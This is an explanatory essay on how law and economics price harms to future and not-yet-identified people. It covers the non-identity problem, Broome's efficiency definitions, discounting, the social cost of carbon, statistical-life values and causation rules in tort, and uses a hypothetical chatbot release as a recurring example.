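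Most courts reject wrongful-life claims, in which a child sues over negligence but would not exist without it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Negligence law normally requires the claimant to be worse off than they would otherwise have been. UK Human Rights Blog's *“Wrongful Life” Revisited* (2021) notes that a child cannot claim on the ground that competent advice would have led the mother to end the pregnancy.

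Toombes's victory shows that a legal system can choose to do without this comparison. But the ruling would help the victims of the Risky Policy less than it might seem, because Toombes could sue a living doctor over a particular consultation, and her mother could testify about what she herself would have done. The result depended largely on which witness the judge believed, and nobody would be alive to testify after two centuries.

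### Whose preferences count

The standard theory of external costs also relies on comparing how the same people fare in different outcomes. One state of the world Pareto dominates another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. A state is efficient if no possible state dominates it. These definitions work when the same people exist in every state. Broome's *Efficiency and future generations* examines cases where they do not, in which the definition of dominance has to specify whose preferences count.

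| Version | State A dominates state B if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| From above | Of the people who exist in A, at least one prefers A and none prefers B | A and B can dominate each other |
| From below | Of the people who exist in B, at least one prefers A and none prefers B | An external cost may no longer count as an inefficiency |
| Narrow | Of the people who exist in both, at least one prefers A and none prefers B | States can dominate one another in a circle |

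Dominance from above gives contradictory rankings if everyone in A prefers A and everyone in B prefers B, because each state then dominates the other. This could happen if the two states contained entirely different people who were all glad to be alive.

Broome shows the trouble with narrow dominance using three people and three possible states. He writes the states as (e, f, Ω), (Ω, e, f) and (f, Ω, e). Each position stands for a person, Ω means that the person does not exist, and everyone prefers a life of type f to a life of type e. With names added, the states look like this:

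| State | Maya | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (e, f, Ω) | e | f | does not exist |
| 2: (Ω, e, f) | does not exist | e | f |
| 3: (f, Ω, e) | f | does not exist | e |

Only Owen exists in both state 1 and state 2, and he prefers state 1, where he has the better life, so state 1 dominates state 2. Only Ruth exists in both state 2 and state 3, and she prefers state 2, so state 2 dominates state 3. But only Maya exists in both state 3 and state 1, and she prefers state 3, so state 3 dominates state 1. Each state is dominated by another, so none is efficient, and a government that always moved to a dominating state would cycle through all three forever. Yet each state contains one person with a life of type e and one with a life of type f, so if we ignore who these people are, there is no reason to prefer one state to another.

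Dominance from below looks more promising. Two states could dominate each other only if the people in each preferred the other, and Broome thinks this unlikely because people tend to adapt to the state they live in. He could not show that adaptation also rules out circles.

The catastrophe does not count against Parfit's Risky Policy under any of the three versions. Suppose people alive today care only about their own standard of living, and everyone prefers a state in which they exist. Then everyone who lives under the Risky Policy prefers it, so it dominates the Safe Policy from above. It also dominates narrowly, because the people who would exist under both policies, those alive now or born fairly soon, gain from it. Neither policy dominates the other from below, because each has future people who would not exist under the alternative.

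### An external cost without an inefficiency

Broome argues that under dominance from below, an external cost need not make an economy inefficient, contrary to the first of the standard lessons.

Suppose smoke from a factory will do £100 of damage to a woman called Lena, who will be born in sixty years. A filter would cost the factory's owner £40 today. On the standard theory, the owner could fit the filter, and Lena's generation could repay £50 through the public debt. The owner would gain £10 and Lena £50. But fitting the filter and moving the money would change how people live, and therefore when some of them have children, so a different woman might be born in Lena's place. Lena would then have no reason to prefer the cleaner state, because she would not exist in it, and the smoky state might therefore be efficient.

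The same reasoning applies to harms between living neighbours. If silencing the confectioner's mortar changed even one later conception, someone in the noisy state might prefer it because they would not exist in the quiet one. The quiet state would then not dominate the noisy one, however much the doctor gained. A definition of efficiency is useless for deciding which harms to correct if it lets anyone whose existence depends on a harm veto its correction.

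### Broome's repair

One possible repair is to ignore identities and compare how well off people are. An economist could pair each person in one state with a person in the other and check whether anyone in the second state is worse off than their partner. Broome rejects this because how well people do depends partly on their temperament. If cutting emissions happened to lead to the birth of some incurably miserable people, the cleaner state might fail the test even though its air had harmed nobody. Pairing is also impossible if the two states contain different numbers of people.

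He therefore proposes a standard, which he calls constrained efficiency, based on the resources that future people receive. "Present people" means everyone who will exist whatever happens, including some who are not yet born, and "future people" means everyone else. In a crude version, state A dominates state B if A passes the Pareto test among present people alone and the future people in A, taken together, get no less of any good than those in B. He adds up private goods such as rice across people, but counts clean air once because everyone shares it.

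The crude version requires that future people get at least as much of every good, so it rules out leaving them fewer roads and cleaner air, even if they would prefer that mixture. Broome's fuller version allows such exchanges, provided the new collection of goods is at least as beneficial as the one future people would have received in state B. One way to judge this is to imagine dividing the new collection among the future people of state B. The collection is good enough if some division would leave none of them with a share they liked less than their original one.

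Suppose, again with invented figures, that state B will have ten future people, each with ten sacks of rice and dirty air. Each would accept having only eight sacks if the air were clean. State A leaves future people clean air and 80 sacks, which is enough to give eight to each of the ten. If present people prefer A, then A dominates B in Broome's sense.

But A may have twenty future people instead of ten. Each would then get four sacks, and if they had the same tastes as the people in B, all of them would be worse off than anyone in B. Broome acknowledges that this is a severe objection. His standard protects only the total that future people inherit, not any individual. It also measures that inheritance by the expected tastes of people in B, many of whom will never exist if the government chooses A.

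Much of the standard theory survives. An external cost still indicates inefficiency, and charging a price equal to it leads to an efficient state if the market has no other flaws. For carbon, people alive today could therefore gain from reducing emissions while leaving behind resources that are no less valuable, which matters if voters refuse to make sacrifices. However, Broome considers only external costs that fall partly on present people. Greenhouse gases impose such costs, but the Risky Policy harms nobody for two centuries, so his proof does not show that it is inefficient.

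### Principles that do not need the same people

A more direct response to the non-identity problem is to hold that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone in particular. Parfit imagined a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first would treat women during pregnancy for a condition that disables their children. The second would find women with a similar condition before they conceive and advise them to wait two months, by which time it would have gone. Each programme would lead to 1,000 more healthy children a year and 1,000 fewer disabled ones. Cancelling the first would leave 1,000 people disabled who would otherwise have been healthy, but cancelling the second would not, because women who waited would have had different children.

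Parfit was inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile. He proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead. By this principle, the Risky Policy is bad if both policies lead to populations of the same size.

Policies rarely leave the size of the population unchanged, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to extend the principle to cases where it changes. One option is to maximise total wellbeing. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion. Maximising the total therefore favours the larger population, whose lives are barely worth living, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average avoids this but has its own absurd results. If everyone alive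 were being tortured, adding people whose torture was slightly milder would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

### Rights that do not depend on being worse off

Some philosophers hold that a decision can violate a person's rights without making them worse off. James Woodward discusses an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his rights. The victims of the Risky Policy could likewise have a right not to be poisoned, held by whoever turned out to exist. A court or regulator could apply this standard without knowing who would otherwise have been born.

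Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient to save his life does him no wrong, because the patient would have agreed. David Velleman replied that being glad to have been born does not waive anything. The rights view may also imply that too many acts are wrong. If bringing a child into slavery violates the child's right not to be a slave, an enslaved couple who cannot escape would act wrongly by having any child, though most people would blame the enslavers instead.

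### Harm below a minimum

A threshold account of harm also allows that these people are victims, but it changes what counts as harming them. On this account, a decision harms people if it leaves them below some normal or decent quality of life, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Someone the Risky Policy leaves with a painful lifelong illness may fall below that level, and would then count as its victim.

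The threshold is difficult to set. Suppose it is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A policy that leads to future people living at 55 harms none of them, even if different people could have lived at 90. A policy that leads to future people living at 49 harms all of them, even if different people could have lived only at 51. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its resources, and the people who come later have much poorer lives than others would have had, though their lives are still well worth living. A low threshold would leave no objection to using up the resources, while a high one could imply that most people in history were harmed by being born.

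### Unlikely people and accepted conclusions

The philosopher Melinda Roberts questions the claim that the victims are no worse off. Before the decision, any particular person is extremely unlikely to exist under either policy. Suppose a possible person, Harry, has a one in a trillion chance of being born either way, and his life would be worth 100 under the Safe Policy and 60 under the Risky Policy. His expected wellbeing is higher under the Safe Policy, so the argument works before the decision. But once Harry exists, the Safe Policy would still almost certainly have left him unborn. The argument also doesn't help when a person could not have existed without the harm, as with some genetic conditions.

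A few writers accept the conclusion that Parfit tried to avoid. Crespi, in *What’s Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, considers sealing the most dangerous waste in steel barrels that would last perhaps 200 years and dropping them into the Pacific. He argues that if actions matter only through their consequences for particular people, we owe nothing to the people the leaks would eventually harm. A cost-benefit analysis should then include those people only as far as people alive today care about them. If most people strongly opposed the dumping, Crespi would respect their wishes, even if he thought their reasoning mistaken.

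On this view, protecting distant people depends on a concern that the argument itself may weaken. Crespi expected support for sacrifices to fall as more people understood the argument. Parfit worried about this too and admitted he would be tempted to suppress it. It is also very hard to believe that a community could avoid all responsibility for a leak by choosing barrels that last long enough for everyone's ancestors to have met different people.

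Parfit's same-number principle helps a great deal in pricing long-lived harms. It lets a regulator count a thousand future illnesses as a cost without asking whether the same thousand people would otherwise have been born. The unresolved disputes about population size matter mainly when a policy would greatly change how many people live.

### Which harms the problem affects

The non-identity problem hardly affects the chatbot release. All 60 million future users join within three years, and anyone conceived after the release would still be a toddler by then. Practically all of the 300 future users the release injures are therefore alive when the firm decides. Without the release, they would still have existed and would have been healthier.

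The release could still affect who is born. If 100 million people spend their evenings differently, some will conceive at different times, and a child born a year later may exist only because of the new version. At first such children are a tiny part of the population, but their share grows as they have children and as older people die. If an effect of the release lasted for generations, it would increasingly fall on people who could not say they would have been better off without the release.

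A data centre's diesel generator can cause both kinds of harm. Its fine particles mostly kill people who were already alive when the operator installed it, and who have the ordinary complaint that the decision made them worse off. Its carbon dioxide will still be warming the climate long after those people are dead, and many of the people it harms then may owe their existence to decisions like the operator's.

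## Estimating a price on behalf of absent people

To charge that generator's operator for the harm, a regulator would need one figure for each death from its fine particles and another for each ton of its carbon dioxide. The people who will die, or who will live in the warmer climate, cannot supply either figure. A corrective tax works without their participation, but someone still has to set the rate. Economists usually estimate these figures from what people alive today give up to avoid similar risks, then discount harms far in the future.

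### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is what a population pays in total for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a dangerous job adds 1 in 10,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death and pays $1,420 a year more than a safe one. If 10,000 workers choose the safe job, they give up $14.2 million between them, and on average one fewer of them dies. The sum for a single worker gives the same answer:

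value of a statistical life = pay given up ÷ reduction in risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million

The $14.2 million figure only converts small risks into money. Hardly any worker would accept that amount in exchange for certain death. The $1 million per injury in the chatbot example could come from the same kind of calculation.

*The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (Greenfield and Partnoy, 2025) describes two sources for such figures. Researchers can ask people in surveys how much money they would want for taking a risk, or they can study what people do, for instance by comparing the wages of coal miners with those in safer work. After US law changed in 1987, most states with rural interstate highways raised the speed limit on them to 65 miles per hour, while a few kept it at 55, so researchers could also compare the time drivers saved with the extra deaths. Studies of behaviour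 assume that people know the risks they take. A miner who underestimates the danger, or who has no other job to go to, will accept less money for the risk than he otherwise would.

The March 2026 update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department started from $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* and has since adjusted the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

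Present people's choices are a reasonable substitute for those of the 60 million future chatbot users, who will sign up within three years. Most of them probably have similar incomes and worries. The substitution is harder to defend for people who differ from those in the studies. Children, for example, don't choose between dangerous and safe jobs. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a statistical life under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. The evidence came from surveys of adults, including parents in Milan and Orlando. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 with a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It objected that there were only four such studies, that none of them concerned product safety, and that the value of protecting someone would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also worried about appearing to inflate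 the benefits of its own rules.

People in the distant future have no living parents who could be asked to answer for them. In *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, the law professor Kysar (2007) distinguished between presuming from living people's behavior that they consent to a risk and presuming the consent of people who have "neither vote, nor voice, nor volition to leave our political community". He also expected people in a much-altered climate to want different things than we do.

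Rising incomes also complicate the estimate. Richer people pay more for safety, so if growth continues, the value of a statistical life should keep rising. If it rose by 2 percent a year and officials discounted at the same rate, a death in 100 years would count as much as a death today. If the value rose faster than the discount rate, the future death would count for more. The economist Kip Viscusi saw no valid reason to favour future people in this way. Kysar replied that the result follows from valuing lives by what people will pay. An agency can avoid this result by using today's figure for everyone, but then it is no longer estimating what future people would pay.

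### Present value and the Ramsey rule

To compare harms at different dates, economists convert each one into a present value, the amount today that they treat as equivalent to it:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future cost is scaled down. For $1 million of harm 100 years from now, a 2 percent rate divides the cost by about 7.24, giving about $138,000. A 7 percent rate divides it by about 868, giving about $1,150. An official who used the higher rate would be willing to spend only about 1/120 as much to prevent the same harm. The US government has used both rates.

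Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, complained that writers often confuse separate reasons for discounting. One is the moral judgment that the wellbeing of later people should count for less. A second is the observation that people do give it less weight when they save and borrow. A third is that future people may be richer, so a dollar matters less to them. A fourth is that money spent preventing a harm could have earned a return elsewhere.

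The Ramsey rule combines impatience with growth:

r = ρ + η × g

- ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If people become four times as rich, an extra dollar counts for a quarter as much when η is 1, and for a sixteenth as much when η is 2.

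The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save, though other economists later derived it from his model. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes its best-known use. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and recommended aggressive action on climate change. The economist William Nordhaus used 5.5 percent and recommended a more moderate policy. He attributed the disagreement to the discount rate, not the science. At Stern's rate, $1 million of harm in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today, and at Nordhaus's it is worth about $4,700.

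### Arguments about market rates

The main argument for using a market rate is that money has other uses. Marks (2011), in *Valuing the Future*, gives the example of spending $1 million today to prevent $2 trillion of environmental damage in 500 years. If the same $1 million earned 3 percent a year for 500 years, it would grow to $2.62 trillion. People alive then could suffer the damage and still be $620 billion better off than if their ancestors had prevented it.

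Market rates, which economists call descriptive rates, also come from choices that real people make. Nordhaus accused the Stern Review of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and imposing its own ethics on everyone else. Descriptive rates seem to avoid this problem.

But the first argument works only if someone keeps the $1 million invested for five centuries and then hands it over. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pointed out in 2014 that no safe asset lasts as long as the effects of warming. If an intervening generation spends the fund, later people suffer the damage without compensation. Marks adds that taxing people today and banking the money does nothing for the future unless it leads to more real investment, such as new factories.

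Kysar made the more fundamental objection that, even if the fund survived, it would compensate people other than those who died. The argument treats "future generations" as one person who loses something and receives something better in return. In the extreme case, a policy could kill every member of a future generation and still look efficient, because the money would go on growing even though nobody would ever use it.

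Kysar also thought that using market rates for large decisions was circular. How fast people use up oil, soil and fresh water helps to determine the return on capital, so they cannot use that return to decide how fast to do so. Defenders of market rates answer that most projects are too small to affect interest rates. Kysar accepted this for minor decisions but not for climate policy, and he noted that the collapse of one local fishery after another had added up to a crisis in the world's oceans.

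Market rates also leave out some people's preferences. Future people cannot lend or borrow today, which may make the rates too high. Living people who care about the distant future may also have little effect on rates. Marks explains that one person's savings make almost no difference to future generations, so even someone who would gladly contribute if everyone else did has little reason to contribute alone. However, according to the Cato Institute's article, market rates also leave out many poor people, who have little to save and urgent uses for money now. Including them might push the rate up.

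### Arguments about pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". If the pure rate of time preference, ρ, is 1.5 percent, the wellbeing of someone in 50 years counts for slightly less than half as much as ours, and the wellbeing of someone in 300 years for about 1 percent as much. It is hard to see how a grandparent could justify this to a grandchild.

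The economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn replied that people already give unequal weight to others' interests. Parents favour their own children over strangers, so it may not be wrong to care less about descendants the more distant they are. This argument might excuse not making large sacrifices for distant descendants, but it is less convincing as an excuse for harming them, since loving their own children more does not entitle parents to dump waste on a stranger's land.

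Other critics feared that treating all generations equally would require enormous sacrifices from the living. Partha Dasgupta calculated that Stern's choices for ρ and η implied saving 97.5 percent of what people produce, assuming no technological progress. He accepted Stern's near-zero ρ but proposed raising η to between 2 and 3. With Stern's growth rate, that would put the discount rate between 2.7 and 4 percent. A person can therefore give everyone's wellbeing nearly equal weight and still discount money fairly steeply, if future people are richer.

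Future people may not all be richer than people today. Revesz and Shahabian expected developed countries to pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, and the people in poor countries who benefit later may still be poorer than those who paid. Discounting for average growth hides this. It also assumes that richer people will value a healthy environment less, as they would anything else money can buy, but they may value it more.

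Marks used a simple example to show why equal treatment of generations doesn't imply a zero discount rate for money. The present generation has $100, and the next generation has only what the present one invests for it. Ten possible projects cost $10 each and return $50, $30, $20, $15, $14, $13, $12, $11, $9 and $8. At a zero rate, the present generation adopts the eight projects that return more than they cost, which leaves it with $20 and the next generation with $165. If it adopts only the first two, each generation has $80.

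### Doing without a discount rate

Kysar and Marks both reject the usual practice of discounting across generations. Kysar pointed out that if we discount out of respect for people's own impatience, the calculation should start when those people are alive. Suppose someone born in 100 years suffers $1 million of harm at the age of 20. Discounting back to her birth at 2 percent gives about $673,000. The usual method also discounts over the century before her birth, when she could not have been impatient, and gives about $93,000.

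Kysar would first ask whether future generations are entitled to a minimum of climate stability, and only then consider efficiency. He treated the other uses of money as one consideration among several. Marks reached a similar position for a more practical reason. Even if everyone agreed on how to divide resources fairly between generations, nobody knows enough about all possible investments to calculate the discount rate that would produce that division. He proposed setting minimum goals for the future, such as clean air, drinkable water and enough energy, and then finding the cheapest way to reach them.

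This removes the need to price each future illness but still requires some discounting, because the cheapest way to have clean water in 100 years depends on whether protecting a river now costs less than building a treatment plant later. Someone must also decide how clean the water should be, and the cost will probably influence that decision. Marks expected people to keep disputing costs and benefits, and thought these were the right things to dispute.

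### Firms that discount more than society

Greenfield and Partnoy argue that even a perfectly calculated price can fail when a company pays it later, because companies discount the future more steeply than society should.

A company that will pay the full cost of the harm it causes may still take too little care if it discounts the future more heavily than society does. Suppose it knows that it will have to pay $1 million in 20 years for harm it causes today. That amount is worth about $554,000 now at society's discount rate of 3 percent, but only about $104,000 at the company's rate of 12 percent. If a precaution costs $300,000, society would want the company to take it, but the company will prefer to pay the $1 million when it falls due.

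Greenfield and Partnoy take as their example the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They imagine that Boeing had foreseen the crashes ten years earlier and had expected to pay $10 million for each death. At a discount rate of 7 percent, Boeing would have spent just over $1.7 billion to prevent them. At 1 percent, which they use as society's rate, prevention would have been worth just over $3.1 billion. They treat the difference of about $1.4 billion as an additional external cost.

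Start-ups have an even weaker incentive, because their investors demand higher returns. Greenfield and Partnoy cite rates of 30 percent or more, and suggest this may help explain why young companies dominated the risky market for electric scooters. Suppose the firm in the chatbot example expected to pay the whole $500 million in damages at the end of the third year. Discounted at 12 percent, the damages are worth about $356 million today, which is more than the $300 million gain, so the firm would cancel the release. Discounted at 30 percent, they are worth about $228 million, so the firm would go ahead.

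One proposed remedy is to increase the damages. For the $1 million harm, a company that discounts at 12 percent would take the right amount of care only if it expected to pay about $5.3 million. A government could also subsidise the precaution. If it paid $200,000 of the $300,000 cost, the company would gain slightly by paying the rest. A $554,000 tax due when the company acts seems simpler, because the company's discount rate doesn't affect a bill due immediately, but the government would have to estimate the harm 20 years early.

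Someone who favours market rates could object that the company's other investments may earn 12 percent. If so, $104,000 would grow to $1 million in 20 years, and spending $300,000 on the precaution would waste money. Greenfield and Partnoy's conclusion therefore depends on society's lower rate being the right standard, and also on firms applying their usual rate to every cost. Investors demand high returns partly because profits are uncertain, which is a poor reason to discount a cost that is almost certain.

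### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of all the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Because the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, this is the most ambitious attempt to price harm to people not yet born. In the model known as GIVE, which researchers at the institute Resources for the Future and the University of California, Berkeley, developed, the calculation has five steps:

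1. Project population, economic growth and greenhouse gas emissions as far as the year 2300.
2. Estimate how those emissions will change temperatures and sea levels.
3. Convert the physical changes into money for each year.
4. Repeat the calculation with one extra ton of carbon dioxide in 2020, and subtract the original damage from the new damage in each year.
5. Discount each year's difference to 2020 and add up the results.

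The researchers run the model 10,000 times with different assumptions about economic growth, population and the climate. Growth affects both the discount rate and the damage, since the same rise in sea level would destroy more valuable property in a richer Miami.

The model gives a cost of $183 per ton with ρ at 0.2 percent and η at 1.24, and $78 with ρ at 0.8 percent and η at 1.57. The Cato Institute's article tested a wider range of values from the economic literature and found costs from $39 to $279 without changing the model's climate assumptions. It also calculated the damage adjusted for future people's higher incomes but not discounted further, which came to $319 per ton. A charge of $183 covers 57 percent of that harm, and $78 covers 24 percent.

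Official US estimates have varied even more.

| Administration | Official cost per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Obama | $42 |
| Trump, first term | $7 or less |
| Biden, 2021 | $51, at a 3 percent discount rate |
| Biden, 2023 | $190, at a 2 percent discount rate |
| Trump, second term | None in general use |

Most of the rise from $51 to $190 came from the lower discount rate, and only a small part came from better modelling. At the old 3 percent rate, GIVE would have produced $78. Discounting mattered as much in earlier rules. Revesz and Shahabian reported that a 2010 regulation on car emissions used values from $5 to $65 per ton, and that the discount rate accounted for the whole difference between $5 and $35.

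In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon. It cited "logical deficiencies", weak science, politicisation and a lack of legislative basis. The administration later told agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law required it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*.

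The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in 2026 and withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Once the agency makes such a finding, the Clean Air Act requires it to regulate the pollutant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains. The same rule repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from 20 April 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reported that, by the agency's own analysis, the repeal would cost more than it saved.

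### A price that no bearer can defend

Between Trump's first term and 2023, the official US price of a ton of carbon dioxide rose at least 27-fold, and by 2025 most federal decisions no longer used a price at all. The people who will bear most of the harm could not object to any of these changes. Companies that pay for emission cuts can lobby and sue if they think the price is too high, and environmental groups can do the same if they think it is too low. But people living in 2200 cannot check whether those groups represent them well.

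The absence of future people is only part of the explanation. Children's safety lost its higher value in 2026 even though parents could protest, and Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* criticises the federal government for ignoring health benefits, some of which would go to people now alive. Living people can at least vote against such decisions. The Cato Institute's article suggests that by electing Trump in 2024, voters implicitly chose a high discount rate for climate damage, though it acknowledges that an election is a blunt way to settle an ethical question. Elections also exclude future people, whose interests the price was supposed to represent.

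The same article argues that the estimates always depended on ethical judgements, which officials disguised as science. This seems right, and it is a good reason to publish those judgements with the estimate, but a weaker reason to have no estimate. An agency that leaves climate damage out of a calculation treats a ton of carbon dioxide as harmless, yet the cost was at least $39 under every ethical view tested in the article.

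### A poor estimate and a price of zero

Greenfield and Partnoy say that regulators need some placeholder for the value of a life, even a crude one. An example shows when a crude price for carbon is better than none. Suppose each ton does $100 of harm, and companies can avoid one ton for $1, another for $2, and so on up to $300. They avoid every ton that costs no more to avoid than the tax. Ideally they would avoid only the first 100 tons. If the tax is too low, the loss is the net benefit of the tons they should have avoided but didn't. If it is too high, the loss is the amount by which avoiding the extra tons costs more than the harm it prevents.

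| Tax per ton | Mistake | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 tons too few avoided | $4,950 |
| $7 | 93 tons too few | $4,278 |
| $42 | 58 tons too few | $1,653 |
| $190 | 90 tons too many | $4,095 |
| $250 | 150 tons too many | $11,325 |

Any tax between zero and about $200, twice the true harm, does better than no tax, so even the $190 tax is an improvement. But a tax based on an estimate that might be several times too high could do more damage than no tax. The result also depends on companies being able to adjust by small amounts. The chatbot firm can only release the chatbot or cancel it, so a tax that is too low may not change its decision.

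A more serious problem is that when a government can price only some harms, pricing them accurately can cause more total harm than pricing none. Suppose the chatbot firm can choose between two designs. Design A would cause $2 million of measurable injuries and $1 million of harm that nobody can measure, such as lost trust in online information. Design B would cause $1 million of measurable injuries and $5 million of unmeasurable harm. Design A is $500,000 more profitable, so without a tax the firm chooses it and causes $3 million of harm. A tax equal to the measurable injuries would cost the firm $1 million more under design A, so the firm would switch to design B and cause $6 million of harm.

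Kysar had a related worry that once government officials have a figure for total welfare, they see anything outside the calculation as a sacrifice of welfare, even if it was left out only because nobody could measure it. That makes it harder to use cost-benefit analysis the way its defenders usually describe it, as one tool among several, with fairness left to other policies. Kysar also worried that a total that looks complete tempts officials to use the calculation in place of their own moral judgment.

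How much this matters depends on whether the measured and unmeasured harms rise and fall together. In the two chatbot designs they move in opposite directions, so a firm limit on the unpriced harm might work better than a price on the measured one. When someone burns fuel, the harms often move together. If a tax on carbon dioxide led the data centre's operator to run its diesel generator for fewer hours, the neighbours would also breathe fewer particles, even if the regulator had never put a price on their deaths.

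## Compensating people who are injured or identified years later

A regulator who sets a tax has to estimate a harm before it happens, whereas a court can wait until someone falls ill, hear what the illness has cost and order the company to pay. The victims can tell the court what they want, so nobody has to guess for them. But an award made 30 years after a decision can influence that decision only if the company expected it at the time and thought the victims could prove their cases.

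### Proof when the risk rises by 1 percent

In most civil cases, claimants must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. When the only evidence is statistical, experts often estimate the chance that a product caused a particular case like this:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The relative risk is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it. The chatbot release raises the risk of injury by 1 percent, so its relative risk is 1.01 and the probability of causation is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1 percent. So none of the 50,500 injured users can win, and the firm pays nothing.

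The probability that a product caused a given injury passes 50 percent only when the product more than doubles the risk. In 1995 a US appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and dismissed claims by families who could not show that it had doubled the risk of birth defects. Under this test, a company's liability jumps once the risk more than doubles. If the chatbot caused 49,000 extra injuries, the probability would be 49.5 percent and the firm would owe nothing for $49 billion of harm. If it caused 51,000, the probability would be 50.5 percent and the firm would owe everyone with the injury a total of $101 billion, about twice the harm it did.

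The formula can also give too low a figure. Suppose the new version caused many injuries in the first year that would otherwise have happened in the third. The final total would hardly change, so the formula would not count those people, though each lost up to two healthy years. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described this problem in 1988. Evidence about one person can raise or lower the figure, which is why the saved conversations matter so much in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

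### Proportional liability

In 1984, the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a different rule for mass exposures. Under proportional liability, each injured person collects their damages multiplied by the probability that the exposure caused the injury. Each injured chatbot user would receive about $9,900, which is $1 million divided by 101. The firm would owe $500 million in total and would cancel the release.

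| Rule | Who collects | Payment each | Firm's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | 50,500 injured users | About $9,900 | $500 million |
| Perfect proof | The 500 users the release injured | $1 million | $500 million |
| Payment for the risk itself | All 100 million users | $5 | $500 million |

A firm that expects any of the last three rules will make the same decision, but the rules differ in who gets the money. This is the main objection of critics of proportional liability. Under that rule, about 99 percent of the money would go to people the firm never injured, while the 500 it did injure would get 1 percent of what they lost. This hardly counts as liability to someone who thinks liability exists to make a wrongdoer repair the harm to a particular victim. A supporter can answer that the ordinary rule gives those 500 people nothing.

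The practical objections seem harder to meet. If each claim costs $20,000 in legal and expert fees, nobody will sue for $9,900. If all 50,500 claimants sue together, a $10 million study would cost each of them only about $200. But the study would have to be very precise. Suppose a court saw 50,500 injuries and believed that 50,200 would have happened anyway, when the true number was 50,000. That error of 0.4 percent would cut the firm's bill from $500 million to $300 million, and the release would no longer lose money.

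Proportional payment works better when the probability of causation is moderate and the science is good. British nuclear employers and unions have run a scheme since 1982 that pays workers with cancer according to the chance that radiation caused it. A worker with a probability of 50 percent or more receives full compensation, and one between 20 and 30 percent receives a quarter. Under the same rules, a chatbot user would get nothing if there were a 1 percent chance that the chatbot caused the harm.

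Proportional liability can also be politically fragile. In May 2006 Britain's highest court ruled that employers who had each exposed a worker to asbestos owed only their own shares of the damages, so the sick worker would bear the share of any employer that had gone bankrupt. Within three months, Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

### DES and the missing manufacturer

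DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women, mainly to prevent miscarriage, from the 1940s until 1971. In 1953 researchers in Chicago published a trial of about 1,600 women, which found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. The drug did the worst harm to people exposed to it before birth.

Doctors in Boston had noticed a very rare vaginal cancer in girls and young women. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues compared eight patients with 32 healthy women of similar age. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the other 32 mothers had. That year the Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, and many more had other problems. Robert Hoover and his colleagues reported in 2011 that 33 percent of exposed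 women had been infertile, compared with 16 percent of unexposed women, and that 53 percent had delivered a baby early, compared with 18 percent.

Causation was therefore much easier to prove for DES than it would be for the chatbot. The cancer is so rare without the drug that a daughter who had it and whose mother took DES could be almost sure of the cause. Even the infertility figures imply a probability of causation slightly above 50 percent. But most daughters could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. Some 200 or more companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and after 20 years the pharmacy records were usually gone.

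Judith Sindell sued several of these companies in California without knowing which one had harmed her. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the state's supreme court ruled four to three that she could go ahead if the companies she sued had together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

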